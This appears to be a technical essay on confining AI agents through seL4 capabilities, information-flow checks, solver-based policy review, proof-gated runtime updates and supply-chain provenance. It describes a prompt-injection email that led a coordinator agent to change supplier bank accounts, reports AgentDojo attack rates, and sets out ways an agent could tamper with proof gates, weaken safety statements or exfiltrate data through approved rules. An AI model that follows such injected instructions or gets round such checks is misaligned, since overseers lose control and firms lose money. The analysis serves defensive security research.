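The team has five agents. The coordinator takes requests from the user and divides the work. The email agent reads suppliers' messages, the invoice agent compares each invoice with the firm's orders and receipts, the approval agent approves payments, and the payment agent makes them. The agents have five tools: the inbox, the firm's records, a calculator, the bank, and a ledger of who did what.

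Agent frameworks typically run all their agents and tools in one process, so an attacker who takes over one agent gets the authority of every agent. Alhindi instead runs each agent and each tool in its own protection domain, a program with its own memory and table of capabilities that starts with no access to any other domain.

An agent can call a tool over a channel only if it holds a capability for that channel. The bank has a separate channel for each of its four functions: approving a payment, making one, reporting the account's status and registering a payee. Each channel carries a badge, a number that the kernel passes to the tool with every call and that the caller cannot change. The tool looks up the badge in a table to find out which agent is calling. A misled email agent therefore cannot record an approval in the approval agent's name.

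A tool call makes the caller wait for the answer, so agents use a delegation link to hand each other work that may take several minutes. The link is a pair of memory regions that only those two agents can access. One agent writes tasks in the first region, and the other reads them there and writes replies in the second. If an agent tries to write to a region it may only read, the kernel stops the agent and informs a supervisor program, which leaves it stopped. Each agent also has its own budget of processor time, and tools run on their caller's budget, so an agent that floods the bank with calls uses up only its own time.

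The team's author sets all of this up before the machine starts, in a short policy file that lists the tools each agent may call and the agents it may hand work to. A program called the generator turns the file into a system description. Microkit, a toolkit for building fixed systems on seL4, then turns the description into a bootable image. The payments team becomes 22 protection domains with 43 channels and 74 memory regions. Half the protection domains contain drivers and network software that the agents need but the policy file doesn't mention. Nobody can add a protection domain or a channel after the machine has started.

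### What the design trusts

Alhindi does not trust the model or any code in an agent's protection domain. Apart from the kernel, the design trusts the following parts, and an AI agent could write any of them.

| Trusted part | What it does | What could happen if an agent wrote it badly |
|---|---|---|
| Policy file | States what each agent may reach | The email agent gets the payment function, and the kernel allows its calls |
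| Generator | Turns the policy file into a system description | An agent gets a channel that the policy file does not mention |
| Tool programs | Hold the data and carry out the calls | The bank makes a payment that nobody approved |
| Supervisor | Stops agents | An agent keeps running after the coordinator asks the supervisor to stop it |
| Device drivers | Operate the network card and other hardware | A device that can write directly to memory overwrites the kernel |
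| Relay | Passes messages between the agents and their model | Someone other than the model chooses every agent's actions |

These parts differ in how much damage they can do. The kernel confines the tools as well as the agents, so a faulty calculator can't make a payment. But if two agents use the same calculator, it could store what one of them sent and include it in a reply to the other, even if the policy allows no link between them. A driver is more dangerous because the seL4 proofs have a gap for devices that write directly to memory.

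The relay has to be trusted even though it can't call any tools. It runs outside seL4, on the host machine, where it adds a secret key to each request, forwards the request to the model and returns the reply. The agents act on those replies, so a malicious relay could tell the approval agent to approve a false invoice and the payment agent to pay it, which would defeat the separation between the two. The model has to be trusted for the same reason. All of Alhindi's agents use the same model, so an invoice that fools the approval agent may well fool the payment agent too.

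An organisation can remove some of these parts from the TCB. For example, it doesn't have to trust the generator if a small program written by another author compares each system description with the policy file. This resembles translation validation. The tools are small C programs, so proofs about them may be practical. A useful theorem would be that the bank never makes a payment without a matching approval.

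The proofs do not cover the kernel in Alhindi's experiments either. It is a debug build running on an emulated 64-bit Arm machine, and the time budgets rely on seL4's mixed-criticality version, whose proof for that architecture is unfinished. The emulator, QEMU, also controls what the agents can reach on the network. The experiments therefore show how well the design works, but not that it has been built with the full assurance of the proofs.

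### A team that breaks a rule its members keep

A correct policy file can still describe an unsafe team of agents. Meta's Rule of Two, a guideline for limiting the damage from prompt injection, forbids any agent to combine all three of these properties: reading untrusted input (U), access to private data (P), and the power to change something or send something out (C). An attacker who steers an agent with all three can make it leak or misuse private data.

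Every agent in the payments team keeps the rule:

| Agent | U | P | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Inbox | | |
| Invoice | | Records | Ledger |
| Coordinator | | Bank status | Payees, ledger, stopping agents |
| Approval | | Records | Approvals, ledger |
| Payment | | Bank status | Payments, ledger |

But the agents also pass text to each other. An instruction in an email can travel from the email agent to the invoice agent and on to the coordinator. It can also reach the approval and payment agents, because they read the notes that the invoice agent writes in the ledger.

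Alhindi wrote a program that looks for such paths before the machine starts. It draws an arrow from agent *x* to agent *y* if *x* can pass text to *y*, either over a delegation link or by writing to a tool that *y* reads. R(U) is the set of agents that untrusted text can reach by following the arrows, and R(P) is the set that private data can reach. F(*a*) is the set of functions that agent *a* can call. The team breaks the Rule of Two if:

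∃*a* ∈ R(U) ∩ R(P) such that F(*a*) contains a function labelled C

Four of the five agents meet this condition. The email agent does not, because it can't change anything. Anjana Rajan of the company Atalanta makes the general point in a keynote abstract for the seL4 Summit (2026) that a system as a whole can remain unpredictable even when every component behaves exactly as proved.

In most deployments, permissions are spread across access tokens, mounted files, network rules and the framework's code, so a diagram like this could easily miss a path. Alhindi's program takes its arrows from the description the kernel enforces, but it still depends on people to label the functions correctly. If an agent wrote the policy file and left the inbox off the list of untrusted sources, R(U) would be empty and the team would pass the check.

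To test the analysis, Alhindi sent the team a malicious email from a supplier's usual address. It contained a genuine invoice, said the supplier had a new bank account, and told any AI assistant to update the account before anyone approved the invoice. In 23 of 40 runs, the note reached the coordinator. In 7 runs the coordinator changed the supplier's account at the bank, and in one it also replaced the accounts of two other suppliers. The attacker received no money during the test because the approval agent had approved each invoice with the old account on file. The next payment would have gone to the new account.

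Alhindi then replaced the email agent with an extractor, a small program that contains no model and returns only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, no part of the note reached any agent and no account changed. Forty runs with one email is a small test, but the result has a clear explanation, since no model read the note.

This fix moves trust from a model to the extractor, a parser that has to process whatever a stranger sends. The analysis treats the extractor's output as safe, but if an agent wrote the extractor and allowed any text as the supplier's name, an attacker could put an instruction there. The fix also suits only teams that need a few fixed fields. A team that summarises customers' messages needs the full text, so its designer would have to remove private data or the power to act from the agents that read the messages, or cut the links that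 carry the text further.

Restricting a link to one direction may not fully work either. Sison shows that a program with read-only access to a page of memory can still signal to the program that writes to that page, through the timing of their shared cache. Preventing this requires a way to clear the relevant part of the cache.

### How many attacks the limits stopped

Alhindi also tested the design on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent a task in a simulated world and hides an attacker's instruction in the data it reads. The test ran 249 attack cases from the banking and Slack suites three times each.

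With AgentDojo's usual setup, 52% of attacks succeeded. When the agent ran on seL4 with capabilities for every function, 48% succeeded, a difference probably due to chance. When the agent held capabilities only for the functions its task needed, 7% succeeded. All three setups gave the model the same list of functions, so it could still try to call ones the agent had no capability for. It did so 2,095 times under attack, and the kernel refused every call.

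These refusals explain most of the improvement. Of the 358 attacks that had succeeded when the agent held every capability, the kernel stopped 233 by refusing a call that the attack needed, and 35 succeeded again. The remaining 90 failed even though the kernel refused none of the functions they needed, in some cases because the model ignored the instruction the second time. Another 17 attacks succeeded only with the restricted set, bringing its total to 52 of 747.

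A second experiment is more informative about confinement because it does not depend on how easily a model is fooled. Alhindi replaced the model with a script that made every call the attacker wanted, as if the attacker controlled all the code in the agent's protection domain. With every capability available, the script succeeded in 248 of the 249 cases. With the restricted set, the kernel blocked 181 of those 248 (73%).

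In both experiments, the attacks that still succeeded used only functions that the user's task needed. In the experiment with the model, about half of these attacks sent money to the attacker with the function the agent needed to pay a bill.

Other defences check what a call contains. CaMeL, one such defence that Alhindi discusses, has a trusted model write a plan from the user's request alone, then tracks where each value came from. It could refuse a payment if the recipient's account came from an email. Alhindi suggests adding such checks in a protection domain that agents cannot bypass. This would block more attacks, but the code that tracks the values would become part of the TCB.

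The benefit may be smaller in real deployments. The experiments used one small model, gpt-4o-mini, and two of AgentDojo's four suites. Newer models may follow hidden instructions more or less often. Alhindi also chose each agent's capabilities from the benchmark's solution to the task, which is close to the best possible choice. Someone who does not know the task in advance would probably grant more capabilities, and more attacks would succeed.

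Restricting the agent's functions may reduce the number of tasks it completes. Without an attack, the agent completed 58% of its tasks with the restricted set and 68% with every function. This difference is not statistically significant, but there were only 37 such tasks, so a real loss of that size is still possible.

### From the description to the running system

The seL4 theorems about integrity and authority confinement assume that the system starts in a state that agrees with the policy. Microkit translates the system description into capDL, a language for listing every kernel object in a system and every capability that each program holds. When the machine starts, a program called the initialiser sets up the starting state by creating those objects and handing out the capabilities. A mistake in the initialiser could give the email agent a channel to the bank even if the policy file,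 the system description and the capDL specification were all correct.

To show that the running system obeys the policy, an organisation needs to establish three things. Write *p* for the authority that the policy allows, *d* for the authority that the capDL specification lists, and auth(*s*) for the authority that programs have in state *s*. In simplified form:

1. The specification lists nothing that the policy forbids: *d* ⊆ *p*.
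2. The initialiser creates a first state *s₀* with only the authority listed: auth(*s₀*) ⊆ *d*.
3. The kernel keeps authority within the policy: if auth(*s₀*) ⊆ *p*, then auth(*sₙ*) ⊆ *p* after any number of steps *n*.

The first two statements give auth(*s₀*) ⊆ *p*, and the third extends the limit to every later state. The third follows from the authority confinement theorem for verified configurations and suitable policies. A program can check the first for each new system. The payments team's readable report of the capDL specification is 60,207 lines long, so a person could not check it reliably.

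The second statement requires a proof about the initialiser. The seL4 team has such a proof for some machines, but Alhindi reports that Microkit's setup code is not yet verified. Work on verifying it began several years ago and continues.

Such a proof would be especially useful where agents change the configuration often, because it would cover every valid specification. If an agent added a tool to the team, the organisation would only have to check the new specification against the policy, without proving anything new about the initialiser. A mistake in the generator, or in Microkit's translation into capDL, would show up as a mismatch between the specification and the policy. The organisation would still have to trust the tools, the relay and the policy.

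### Checking permission changes with a solver

Few organisations run their agents on seL4, and many change their agents' permissions while the agents are working. NVIDIA (2026) offers OpenShell, a runtime that supports such changes. Its gateway manages the sandboxes and their policies, its supervisor checks outgoing requests and controls the use of credentials, and the sandbox restricts files and processes. Its policy prover checks whether a policy stays within a ceiling the organisation has set.

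NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes how an agent can ask for more access. When OpenShell refuses a network request, the agent may propose a rule that names a program, a host and a type of request. For example, the rule might let GitHub's command-line tool update files in one documentation folder. A developer outside the sandbox approves the rule or rejects it with a reason, and an approved rule takes effect without a restart. The agent can explain its request, but NVIDIA tells developers to judge the rule rather than the explanation.

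Judging every rule takes time, and testing can miss a bad one. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) warns that an agent may write a policy that fits the existing tests and then fails in production. To address this, Google has released a checker for its own rule language, CEL. Like OpenShell's prover, the checker uses Z3, a solver that looks for values that make a logical formula true. If none exist, Z3 can often prove that.

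To compare a new policy with a ceiling, the prover can ask Z3 whether there is a request *x* that the policy allows and the ceiling forbids:

∃*x*: new(*x*) ∧ ¬ceiling(*x*)

Here *x* stands for a program, a host, a port, a request type and so on. Suppose the ceiling lets agents read from GitHub but not write to it, and an agent proposes a rule that allows both. Z3 can return a specific write request as a counterexample. If no counterexample exists, the new policy stays within the ceiling. NVIDIA says the prover can identify a "concrete action" that exceeds the ceiling, which reviewers can then assess.

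*What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) traces the method to earlier work on access policies at Amazon's cloud business. Some policy languages are so expressive that no program can always compare two policies. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives this as one reason OpenShell is adopting Cedar, a language in which such comparisons are decidable, meaning a program can always settle them.

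A developer on the project, zredlined (2026), in *feat(policy): add agentic approval loop*, went further in May and drafted a mode in which the gateway approves some proposals by itself. The organisation has to switch this mode on. The prover then asks four questions about each proposed change:

- Can a program now reach the special network addresses where cloud machines obtain credentials?
- Can a program that uses a protocol the proxy cannot inspect reach a host for which the sandbox has a credential?
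- Can a program use a credential at a host where it could not do so before?
- Can a program make a new type of request, such as a write, at a host where it could already use a credential?

If the change allows nothing that was previously denied, the gateway approves it in about a second. Otherwise a person has to decide. In a demonstration, the gateway let an agent read a public file straight away but held back its request to write to a GitHub repository.

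All four questions concern credentials, not where an agent can send data. Suppose an agent has private files in its sandbox and proposes a rule that lets it contact an attacker's server. If the sandbox holds no credential for that server, the answer to all four questions is no, and the draft's automatic mode would approve the rule. The agent could then upload the files, which is the leak that concerned Lampson in 1973. Automatic approval under these questions is therefore not proof of confinement. A ceiling that lists the permitted hosts would prevent this leak.

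The prover's results also depend on several inputs that have to be trusted. An early proposal in the OpenShell project gave the solver the policy, a description of the available credentials, and a registry of what each program can do. If an agent wrote the registry and left out a program's ability to upload files, the solver could conclude that the program was safe, and that conclusion would follow correctly from the incomplete registry. The May draft records whether a credential is present, but not what it permits, so even a read-only credential triggers a review. This is inconvenient but safe.

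The code that prepares the solver's input must also be correct. The draft fixed a problem that let OpenShell silently merge an agent's proposed rule into an existing rule for an outside service, which hid the agent's contribution from the prover. It also stops agents from giving their rules names reserved for such services, which would have allowed the same thing.

Some kinds of permission are not in the formal model. A later trial in the OpenShell project checked policies against a maximum set of permissions and covered ordinary network connections and two common web protocols. When a policy used something outside the model, the check refused to approve it. That is the right default, because the solver cannot find violations involving permissions outside the model, and the policy could otherwise appear safe.

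A result from Z3 applies to the policy, which other code has to enforce. In OpenShell, that code includes the supervisor, the sandbox and the operating system beneath them. If the supervisor interprets a rule differently from the prover, an agent can make a request that the prover ruled out. An organisation could use a similar solver with seL4, whose proofs cover more of the enforcement, but it would still have to trust the programs that interpret web requests.

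### Agents created at run time

Alhindi's analysis works only if the designer knows the whole team of agents in advance. That suits an accounts office, but many agents start others as they work. A program on seL4 can create a new component while the system is running, give it copies of its own capabilities and revoke them later. Microkit's fixed systems do not allow this. In systems that do, no file lists in advance every capability that each agent will hold.

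Copying a capability never adds rights, so an agent cannot give a helper more rights than it holds. If the first agent in a group holds the set of rights *A*, and nobody outside the group grants any rights, every agent in the group holds a subset of *A*.

This limit is often too loose to be useful. An agent that starts both email readers and payment agents must hold the capabilities for both jobs. It can read untrusted text, reach private data and make payments, so it breaks the Rule of Two by itself.

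A safer design would use a program with no model in it to start agents. This program would hold the capabilities and create agents only from a short list of templates, such as "email reader" or "payment agent". A designer could then apply Alhindi's analysis to the templates. If all email readers have the same channels and links, a hundred of them open the same paths between templates as one would. This orchestrator would need its own proof because it can hand out every capability.

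Revoking a capability raises another problem, because an agent keeps what it has already read. Suppose an agent reads a malicious email, loses access to the inbox, and later receives capabilities for the firm's records and for payments. It never holds all three properties at once, so a check of its current capabilities would find nothing wrong. But the hidden instruction is still in its conversation. The analysis has to count every label the agent has ever had:

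labels after a grant = labels before it ∪ labels of the new functions

An agent's labels must also pass to any agent that receives text from it, including a helper that starts with a copy of its conversation. The organisation can reset the labels by starting a new agent with an empty conversation, as long as the new agent doesn't read the old one's notes.

Some developers are working on policies that depend on past events. Raman mentions them as a future direction for OpenShell. *Tether* (2026) describes a policy engine, with machine-checked proofs, that updates a record of the agent's security state after each action. The engine relies on a separate part of the system to infer what the agent did from its processes, files and network calls. If that part fails to detect that the agent read the email, the engine can apply its rules correctly and still allow the payment.

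## How can agents change the runtime without gaining authority?

Agents can change the software that confines them without gaining authority if each new version is accepted only with a proof that it still confines them, and if they cannot alter the acceptance gate that checks the proof. Parts of this arrangement already exist. The seL4 project merges changes to its verified code only with working proofs, and L3M, a runtime that Amazon researchers published in September 2026, lets agents add their own tools within limits that Lean checks. The organisation still has to decide who holds the keys and who may change the rules.

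### An argument by induction

The argument that follows is a reconstruction. It combines ideas from several works, none of which states it in this form.

Let *V₀* be the first version of the enforcing code and *Vₙ* the version after *n* changes. Let *P* be the property that each agent can reach only what the policy allows, where the policy gives no agent write access to the gate or to the statement of *P*. The argument has three premises:

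1. The first version has the property: *P*(*V₀*).
2. As long as no agent has tampered with the gate or the statement of *P*, the organisation installs *Vₙ₊₁* only after the gate has checked a proof of *P*(*Vₙ₊₁*).
3. If *P*(*Vₙ*) holds, no agent can tamper with the gate or the statement of *P* while *Vₙ* is running.

If *Vₙ* has *P*, the gate is still intact when the next version arrives, so the next version also has *P*. Since the first version has *P*, every version does.

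The argument doesn't depend on who wrote the versions, so agents could write all of them. When changes are checked by review, each one adds a small chance of breaking enforcement. With a proof gate, the main risks are instead a wrong statement of *P* and a bug in the proof checker. Honest changes don't add to either risk, but each submission gives a dishonest author another chance to exploit a checker bug.

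Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines*, first published in 2003, describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The design was theoretical, and a proof that a rewrite is useful does not show that it preserves confinement.

Jared Davis built a working chain of this kind for proof checkers. His dissertation, *A self-verifying theorem prover*, starts with a checker that accepts only the most basic logical steps and is simple enough for people to judge by reading and discussing it. Ten more levels follow, each accepting new kinds of steps that make proofs shorter. Each checker verifies the next, and all of them accept only formulas that the first would also accept, as Kookamara explains on the project's site. Davis and Myreen (2015) extended the result to the machine code in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*. An organisation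 could replace the checker in its gate in the same way, by using the old checker to check a proof that the new one accepts nothing the old one wouldn't.

For agent runtimes, the closest test is *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026), which took an open runtime through six releases, one of which let the runtime modify itself. Programs checked the runtime's safety invariants at each release, and the original invariants held throughout, unchanged. However, six releases is a short series, and the study did not try to get a bad version through.

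### Where the argument can fail

Most organisations can't use the argument yet because nobody has proved that their first version has *P*. Without that proof, showing that each later change makes the runtime no worse doesn't show that the runtime has *P*.

The gate may also run on machines that agents administer. Suppose the agents work on machines with a verified kernel, but the gate runs as a job on an ordinary build server that some agents maintain. One of those agents could replace the proof checker with a program that accepts everything, or put its own binary where the other machines fetch their updates. The theorem about the verified kernel would still be true, but it would not protect the gate. *P* has to cover every machine that can affect the gate, or people have to keep agents off those machines.

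A well-protected gate can still fail if it processes an agent's files carelessly. The instructions for Lean's *Comparator*, which checks whether a proof establishes the right statement, assume that the user has not already compiled the submitted file on the same machine, because compiling it could let the file alter the trusted statement. The Lean Language Reference warns that no meaningful check is possible once malicious code has compromised the machine. Comparator's sandbox also had a vulnerability, which the recommended command works around until Linux 7.1 fixes it. A gate should therefore start each check on a clean machine.

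*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a general reason for keeping the gate outside the code that agents can change. A program that can rewrite all of its own source can rewrite any safety rule in it, along with the code that enforces the rule. Only a mechanism the program cannot modify can enforce the rule unconditionally.

A revision of *P* that bypasses the gate would also break the chain. Organisations will need to revise *P* when they add new tools or kinds of network access. Suppose the statement of *P* is kept in an ordinary repository, where one agent can propose a change and another can approve it. An agent that can't finish a proof changes "no agent can write to the gate" to "no agent can write to the gate without logging it". The next version of the runtime satisfies the new statement, and an agent then logs its request and replaces the gate, even though every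 proof was valid.

The gate itself can handle one kind of revision. It can accept a new property *P′* if the author supplies a proof that *P′* is at least as strong as *P*:

∀*v*: *P′*(*v*) ⟹ *P*(*v*)

Any version that has *P′* then also has *P*. People have to decide on every other revision, which will include most new permissions.

Rules that agents cannot change can still be wrong. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that edits its own runtime. Its operators never gave it access to the programs that score its work, or to their credentials. But two of the verifiers the operators wrote were exploitable for a full iteration before the operators fixed them.

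### Changes that nobody can prove safe

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no program can, in general, accept every update that improves an agent and reject every update that doesn't. A proof gate that never accepts a bad change must therefore reject some good ones. For confinement, rejecting good changes is better than accepting bad ones, but it also tempts people in a hurry to bypass the gate.

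One alternative is a statistical gate, which admits a change if tests show with enough confidence that it helps. Over a long series of changes, even a small chance of error each time adds up, so *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) shrinks the chance of error it allows for each round:

δₖ = δ₀ / (*Z* · *k* · log²(*k* + 1))

Here δₖ is the allowance for round *k*, and the constant *Z* makes all the allowances add up to the total δ₀, however many rounds there are. The hundredth round gets about 1/4,400 of the first round's allowance, so it needs much stronger evidence. This method suits average performance, which tests can measure, better than confinement, where tests can miss a rare escape route that an agent could look for.

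### How L3M admits tools that agents write

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime in which agents write some of their own tools. For example, an agent that repeatedly reads every file in a folder to collect unfinished tasks can write a Lean program to collect them. The runtime offers the program as a tool the next time the agent starts, and the model then needs to read only the program's summary.

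Capability tokens limit what such programs can do. A person writes the first agent's grant, which lists what the agent may do. When an agent starts, L3M creates one token for each kind of authority in its grant. The network token, for example, lists the hosts the agent may contact. Every function that uses files, the network, other programs or the model requires a token as an argument, so code without a network token cannot call the function that fetches web pages. The code that carries out the call then checks the token's limits again.

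These tokens do the same job as seL4's capabilities but are protected differently. The seL4 kernel keeps capabilities in memory that programs cannot access. In L3M, only the module that defines a token can create one, and a linter searches the compiled definitions for attempts to bypass this restriction. The linter stops the build if it finds one or if code outside a short list of modules writes files or starts programs directly. Eisenach and colleagues have not proved that tokens are unforgeable, so the protection depends on the linter and the Lean compiler.

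L3M makes three checks before it offers an agent's program as a tool:

1. **Form.** The program must be a single expression that uses only permitted building blocks and adds no axioms to Lean's standard three. L3M checks the form before Lean fully processes the program, because that processing can run code.
2. **Type.** The program must list the kinds of access it uses, and Lean's type checker rejects it if it uses any other kind.
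3. **Authority.** The agent's tokens must cover everything on the list.

The program that collects unfinished tasks lists file reading as the only access it needs. If its author added a line that sent the files to a website, the type check would fail. If the author also added network access to the list, L3M would offer the program only to an agent with a network token, and the program could contact only the hosts on that token. People can therefore tell from the list, without reading the code, the most that a program could do.

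Eisenach and colleagues have proved that L3M admits only programs whose directly named building blocks are all on the permitted list. They rely on the design and on tests, rather than a proof, for the claim that the three checks together would confine a malicious program.

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) gives conditions under which a new version that stays within the old version's authority can complete by default only tasks that the old version could already have completed with some permitted help. Under these conditions, new tools can greatly reduce the resources that tasks require, but only a change of permissions can make new tasks possible. This suggests that people should spend more time on permission changes than on new tools.

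### Why a child agent cannot get more than its parent

An L3M agent can start a child agent and ask the runtime to give the child a grant. The central theorem, in simplified notation, is:

restrict(parent, request) ≤ parent

Here restrict keeps the part of the request that the parent's grant also contains, and ≤ means that the first grant allows nothing that the second forbids. When an agent asks for a child, L3M looks up the parent's grant in a ledger that agents cannot write to. If the request goes beyond that grant, L3M refuses all of it. An orchestrator could instead trim the request to what the parent holds, but refusing makes attempts to overreach easier to notice.

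Even the first child's grant can extend beyond the first agent's grant. Each agent has its own branches, which are separate lines of work in the shared repository, and its child gets some access to them even though the parent's stored grant doesn't list them. Eisenach and colleagues give a counterexample to the claim that every descendant's grant lies within the first agent's grant. They then prove a corrected version, in which a descendant's grant lies within the first agent's grant plus the branches and mail rights that belong to each ancestor.

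The corrected theorem still leaves two gaps. An agent can extend its grandchild's grant, and L3M checks the extension only against the agent's own grant, so the grandchild may end up with more authority than its parent. The theorem also stops applying once a person changes a grant, because people can grant anything.

### What L3M trusts and what it does not claim

The trusted computing base of L3M includes:

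- Lean's proof checker and compiler
- six small C files that make system calls
- the Linux kernel
- the programs git, tmux, unshare and timeout
- a fixed list of certificate authorities, which vouch for websites
- the model provider's service
- the settings and ledger that record who holds which grant
- the person who writes the first grant and answers requests for approval.

Linux is by far the largest part of the enforcing code on this list. An agent that exploits a flaw in Linux can bypass L3M's checks, so the theorems about L3M are no substitute for a verified kernel.

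Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theorem about the whole runtime. Each theorem covers one check, and they argue but don't prove that the checks work together. They also don't prove that a malicious Lean file can't affect the machine while L3M loads it. Covert channels are out of scope. An agent allowed to read a secret key and publish files can also publish the key. A person can also grant an agent a shell outside the sandbox. Then only a review by another model, and sometimes by a person, prevents the agent from rewriting its own grant.

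L3M therefore fits only part of the induction. It lets agents add tools without changing the enforcing code, so the gate is needed less often. But L3M is itself a Lean project that agents could work on. A change that breaks one of its theorems does not build, but "a change that edits the theorem does", as the researchers put it. To prevent this, they recommend that someone other than the agent making the improvements hold the specification and the criteria for judging it, under a separate grant. They also recommend that the judging cover the assumptions behind each proof.

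### Separating the author from the approver

L3M applies separation of duties in several places so that no single party can complete a dangerous task alone. For example, an agent can issue grants to its children but not to itself. It can also propose a new version of its standing instructions for other agents to share, but only a person can publish it.

The clearest case concerns Makefiles, which are lists of commands for building software. An agent may edit a Makefile but may not run the edited version until a person approves it. The approval command computes a hash of the Makefile, the files it includes and the scripts it calls, and stores the hash where agents cannot write. L3M then runs the Makefile only if:

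H(current files) = H(approved files)

Any edit after approval changes the hash and cancels the approval, so an agent can't get a harmless version approved and then swap in a harmful one. But a script that chooses another file to load while running could still bring in code the hash does not cover.

The hash ties an approval to exact bytes, but it can't show that the person understood them. Eisenach and colleagues cite a finding that people approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. They try to reduce the number of requests by having a second model first discuss with the agent any action that L3M can neither undo nor limit in advance. A person decides only if the two still disagree. In their test on shell commands, 2.4% of the reviewed commands went to a person.

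They treat this review as a way to save people's attention and rely on the tokens to set the limits. That seems right, because two agents that run the same model can make the same mistake, or the same hidden instruction can steer both. Giving the agents separate accounts therefore meets the formal requirement for separation of duties without achieving its purpose.

### What agents must never control

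A proof competition is a useful model for an organisation's rules because entrants have an incentive to cheat. In one benchmark in Lean's package index, entrants may edit their submission and its helper files, but they should not edit the statement to be proved, the file that connects it to the submission, or the settings for the checker and the build. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), agents rewrite much of their own code, but a fixed runtime checks every proof again instead of relying on their claims of success. If the runtime detects a change to a protected file, it reverts or rejects the change and records it.

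The protected list has to be longer for enforcement code. Agents can read most of the items on it and suggest changes to them, but only people should be able to make those changes.

| Item | What an agent could do if it controlled the item |
|---|---|
| The statement of *P* and the definitions it uses | Replace the theorem with an easier one |
| The list of permitted axioms and the proof settings | Assume the result, or skip the proof |
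| The gate's code, its proof checkers and its machine | Accept any version |
| The key that signs accepted versions | Install a version that never passed the gate |
| The keys that people use to approve changes | Approve its own changes |
| The list of approvers and the first agent's grant | Appoint itself, or start with more authority |

The people who approve changes and the gate need separate signing keys. Each approver should keep their key on a physical device, so that an agent working on their computer cannot copy it. The gate should sign the versions it accepts with a key that never leaves its machine. If machines run only versions with both kinds of signature, a careless approver or a faulty gate alone cannot let a bad version in.

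### Approval rules and provenance

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for showing where software came from and how people controlled changes to it. SLSA's *Source* sets four levels. At the highest, two trusted persons must agree to every change to a protected branch and approve the final version, including any edits made during review. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so a change submitted by an agent needs two human reviewers, while a change submitted by a person needs one other person to review it. The Claude Code team aims to involve at most one person in most changes, which would not meet this level.

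SLSA makes an exception for a "trusted robot", which an organisation may allow to merge changes without two reviewers. The robot must be automation whose identity and code nobody can influence alone. SLSA's examples are programs that copy code between repositories and Dependabot, which updates a project's dependencies. A coding agent might meet this definition even though prompt injection can steer it, because the injection doesn't change its code. An organisation would do better to reserve the exception for simple programs such as the proof gate, which a persuasive comment can't influence.

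SLSA's *Build* covers the step from source code to finished program. The build system produces and signs provenance, a record of the source and process that produced a file. At the highest level, a project's own build commands must not be able to access the signing key. This matters when agents write those commands, because an agent that obtained the key could sign a false record for any program.

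Organisations have begun to apply these records to agents. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes software that checks an agent's description of itself. The software verifies the signature, confirms that the description came from the expected repository and build process, and looks for an entry in a public log. TODO Group (2026) describes OpenFab, in which an AI writes code and a set number of people must then approve it, so that no author can merge a change alone.

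Provenance can show that a program was built from reviewed source through an approved process, but it does not reveal flaws that the review missed. It complements proofs, which can show what a program does but not whether that program is the one on the machine.

### A proof gate in daily use

The seL4 project already uses both proofs and human review to control changes to its kernel. According to seL4's *Pull Requests*, nobody may merge a change to the kernel's main branch unless the proofs still work or the change comes with updated proofs. Every change needs at least one approving review, and substantial ones should usually have two. seL4's contribution guide adds that anyone may review a change, but only Committers appointed by the project's technical committee can merge it.

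An automatic check saves a lot of proof work by comparing the verified source code before and after a change. If that code is the same, the change does not affect the proofs. The check is sensible, but it lets changes that touch only unverified code pass without any proof. The serious faults that the project fixed in July 2026 were in parts that the proofs did not cover. An organisation whose agents change unverified code needs to review those changes more strictly than changes to verified code.

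The rules also allow a Committer to approve exceptions to the required tests. Exceptions can be useful in an emergency, but they let one person bypass the tests. An organisation that expects agents to imitate or persuade its staff should require two people to approve each exception.

### Emergency fixes

AI makes emergencies more likely. Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026) say in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* that language models can find vulnerabilities and write patches faster than any human team. If attackers find a flaw in the enforcing code, the organisation may not be able to wait for a proof before patching it.

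The safest response is to take authority away by switching off the faulty tool or reducing the agents' grants, which usually needs no new proof. L3M has a theorem for this case, which shows that any token created by a narrower grant would also have been created by the wider one. The organisation can also go back to an older version that has a proof, if that version doesn't have the flaw.

Sometimes the organisation has to install an emergency patch without a proof, which breaks the induction for later versions too. Suppose *V₈* is such a patch and the gate accepts a proof about *V₉* a week later. That result is unreliable, because *V₈* may have let an agent alter the gate. The organisation has to restore the gate and the statement of *P* from copies that no agent could reach during that week, and then check *V₉* again. Alternatively, it can stop its agents until *V₈* has a proof, so that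 they can't tamper with anything in the meantime.

SLSA has a similar rule for its controls. If an organisation turns off a control such as two-person review, it can't later claim that the control has applied continuously, and has to restart that claim from a later version. Recording each emergency this way also shows managers how often people bypass the gate.

### Is proof-gated change too slow?

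Checking proofs is already fast enough for most changes. In seL4's public records from summer 2025, proof runs took between about 16 minutes and just over three hours. If checks can run in parallel, two machines could handle the 400 changes a month in the earlier example, even if each check took three hours.

Writing and repairing the proofs takes longer. Agents needed several hours to repair the xv6 proofs after each recompilation, and changes to invariants took more work and more human help. This would be too slow for an organisation that wants to install hundreds of different kernels a month. But few need to, because most code that agents write is not enforcing code, and a design like L3M's moves many of the remaining changes into tools that don't need a new proof.

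Amazon's policy language Cedar shows that a commercial team can use proofs with moderate effort. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a readable model of Cedar in 1,673 lines of Lean and proofs of its properties in another 5,714. One property is that a request fails if any policy forbids it. All the proofs check in about three minutes. The product is 15,693 lines of Rust. About a quarter of that is the parser, which reads policy files and has no counterpart in the model.

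The team compares the Rust code with the model on millions of random inputs, spending six hours a day on each kind of test, but did not prove that the two match. The random tests found 21 bugs, and the proof work found four, including one that could make the policy validator run forever. The tests had missed that bug because they were extremely unlikely to generate an input that triggered it. This approach takes less work than a full proof, but an agent that wrote the Rust code could hide a flaw that only one rare input triggers. It suits enforcement code that changes too often for full proofs, as long as the organisation treats the match as tested rather than proved.

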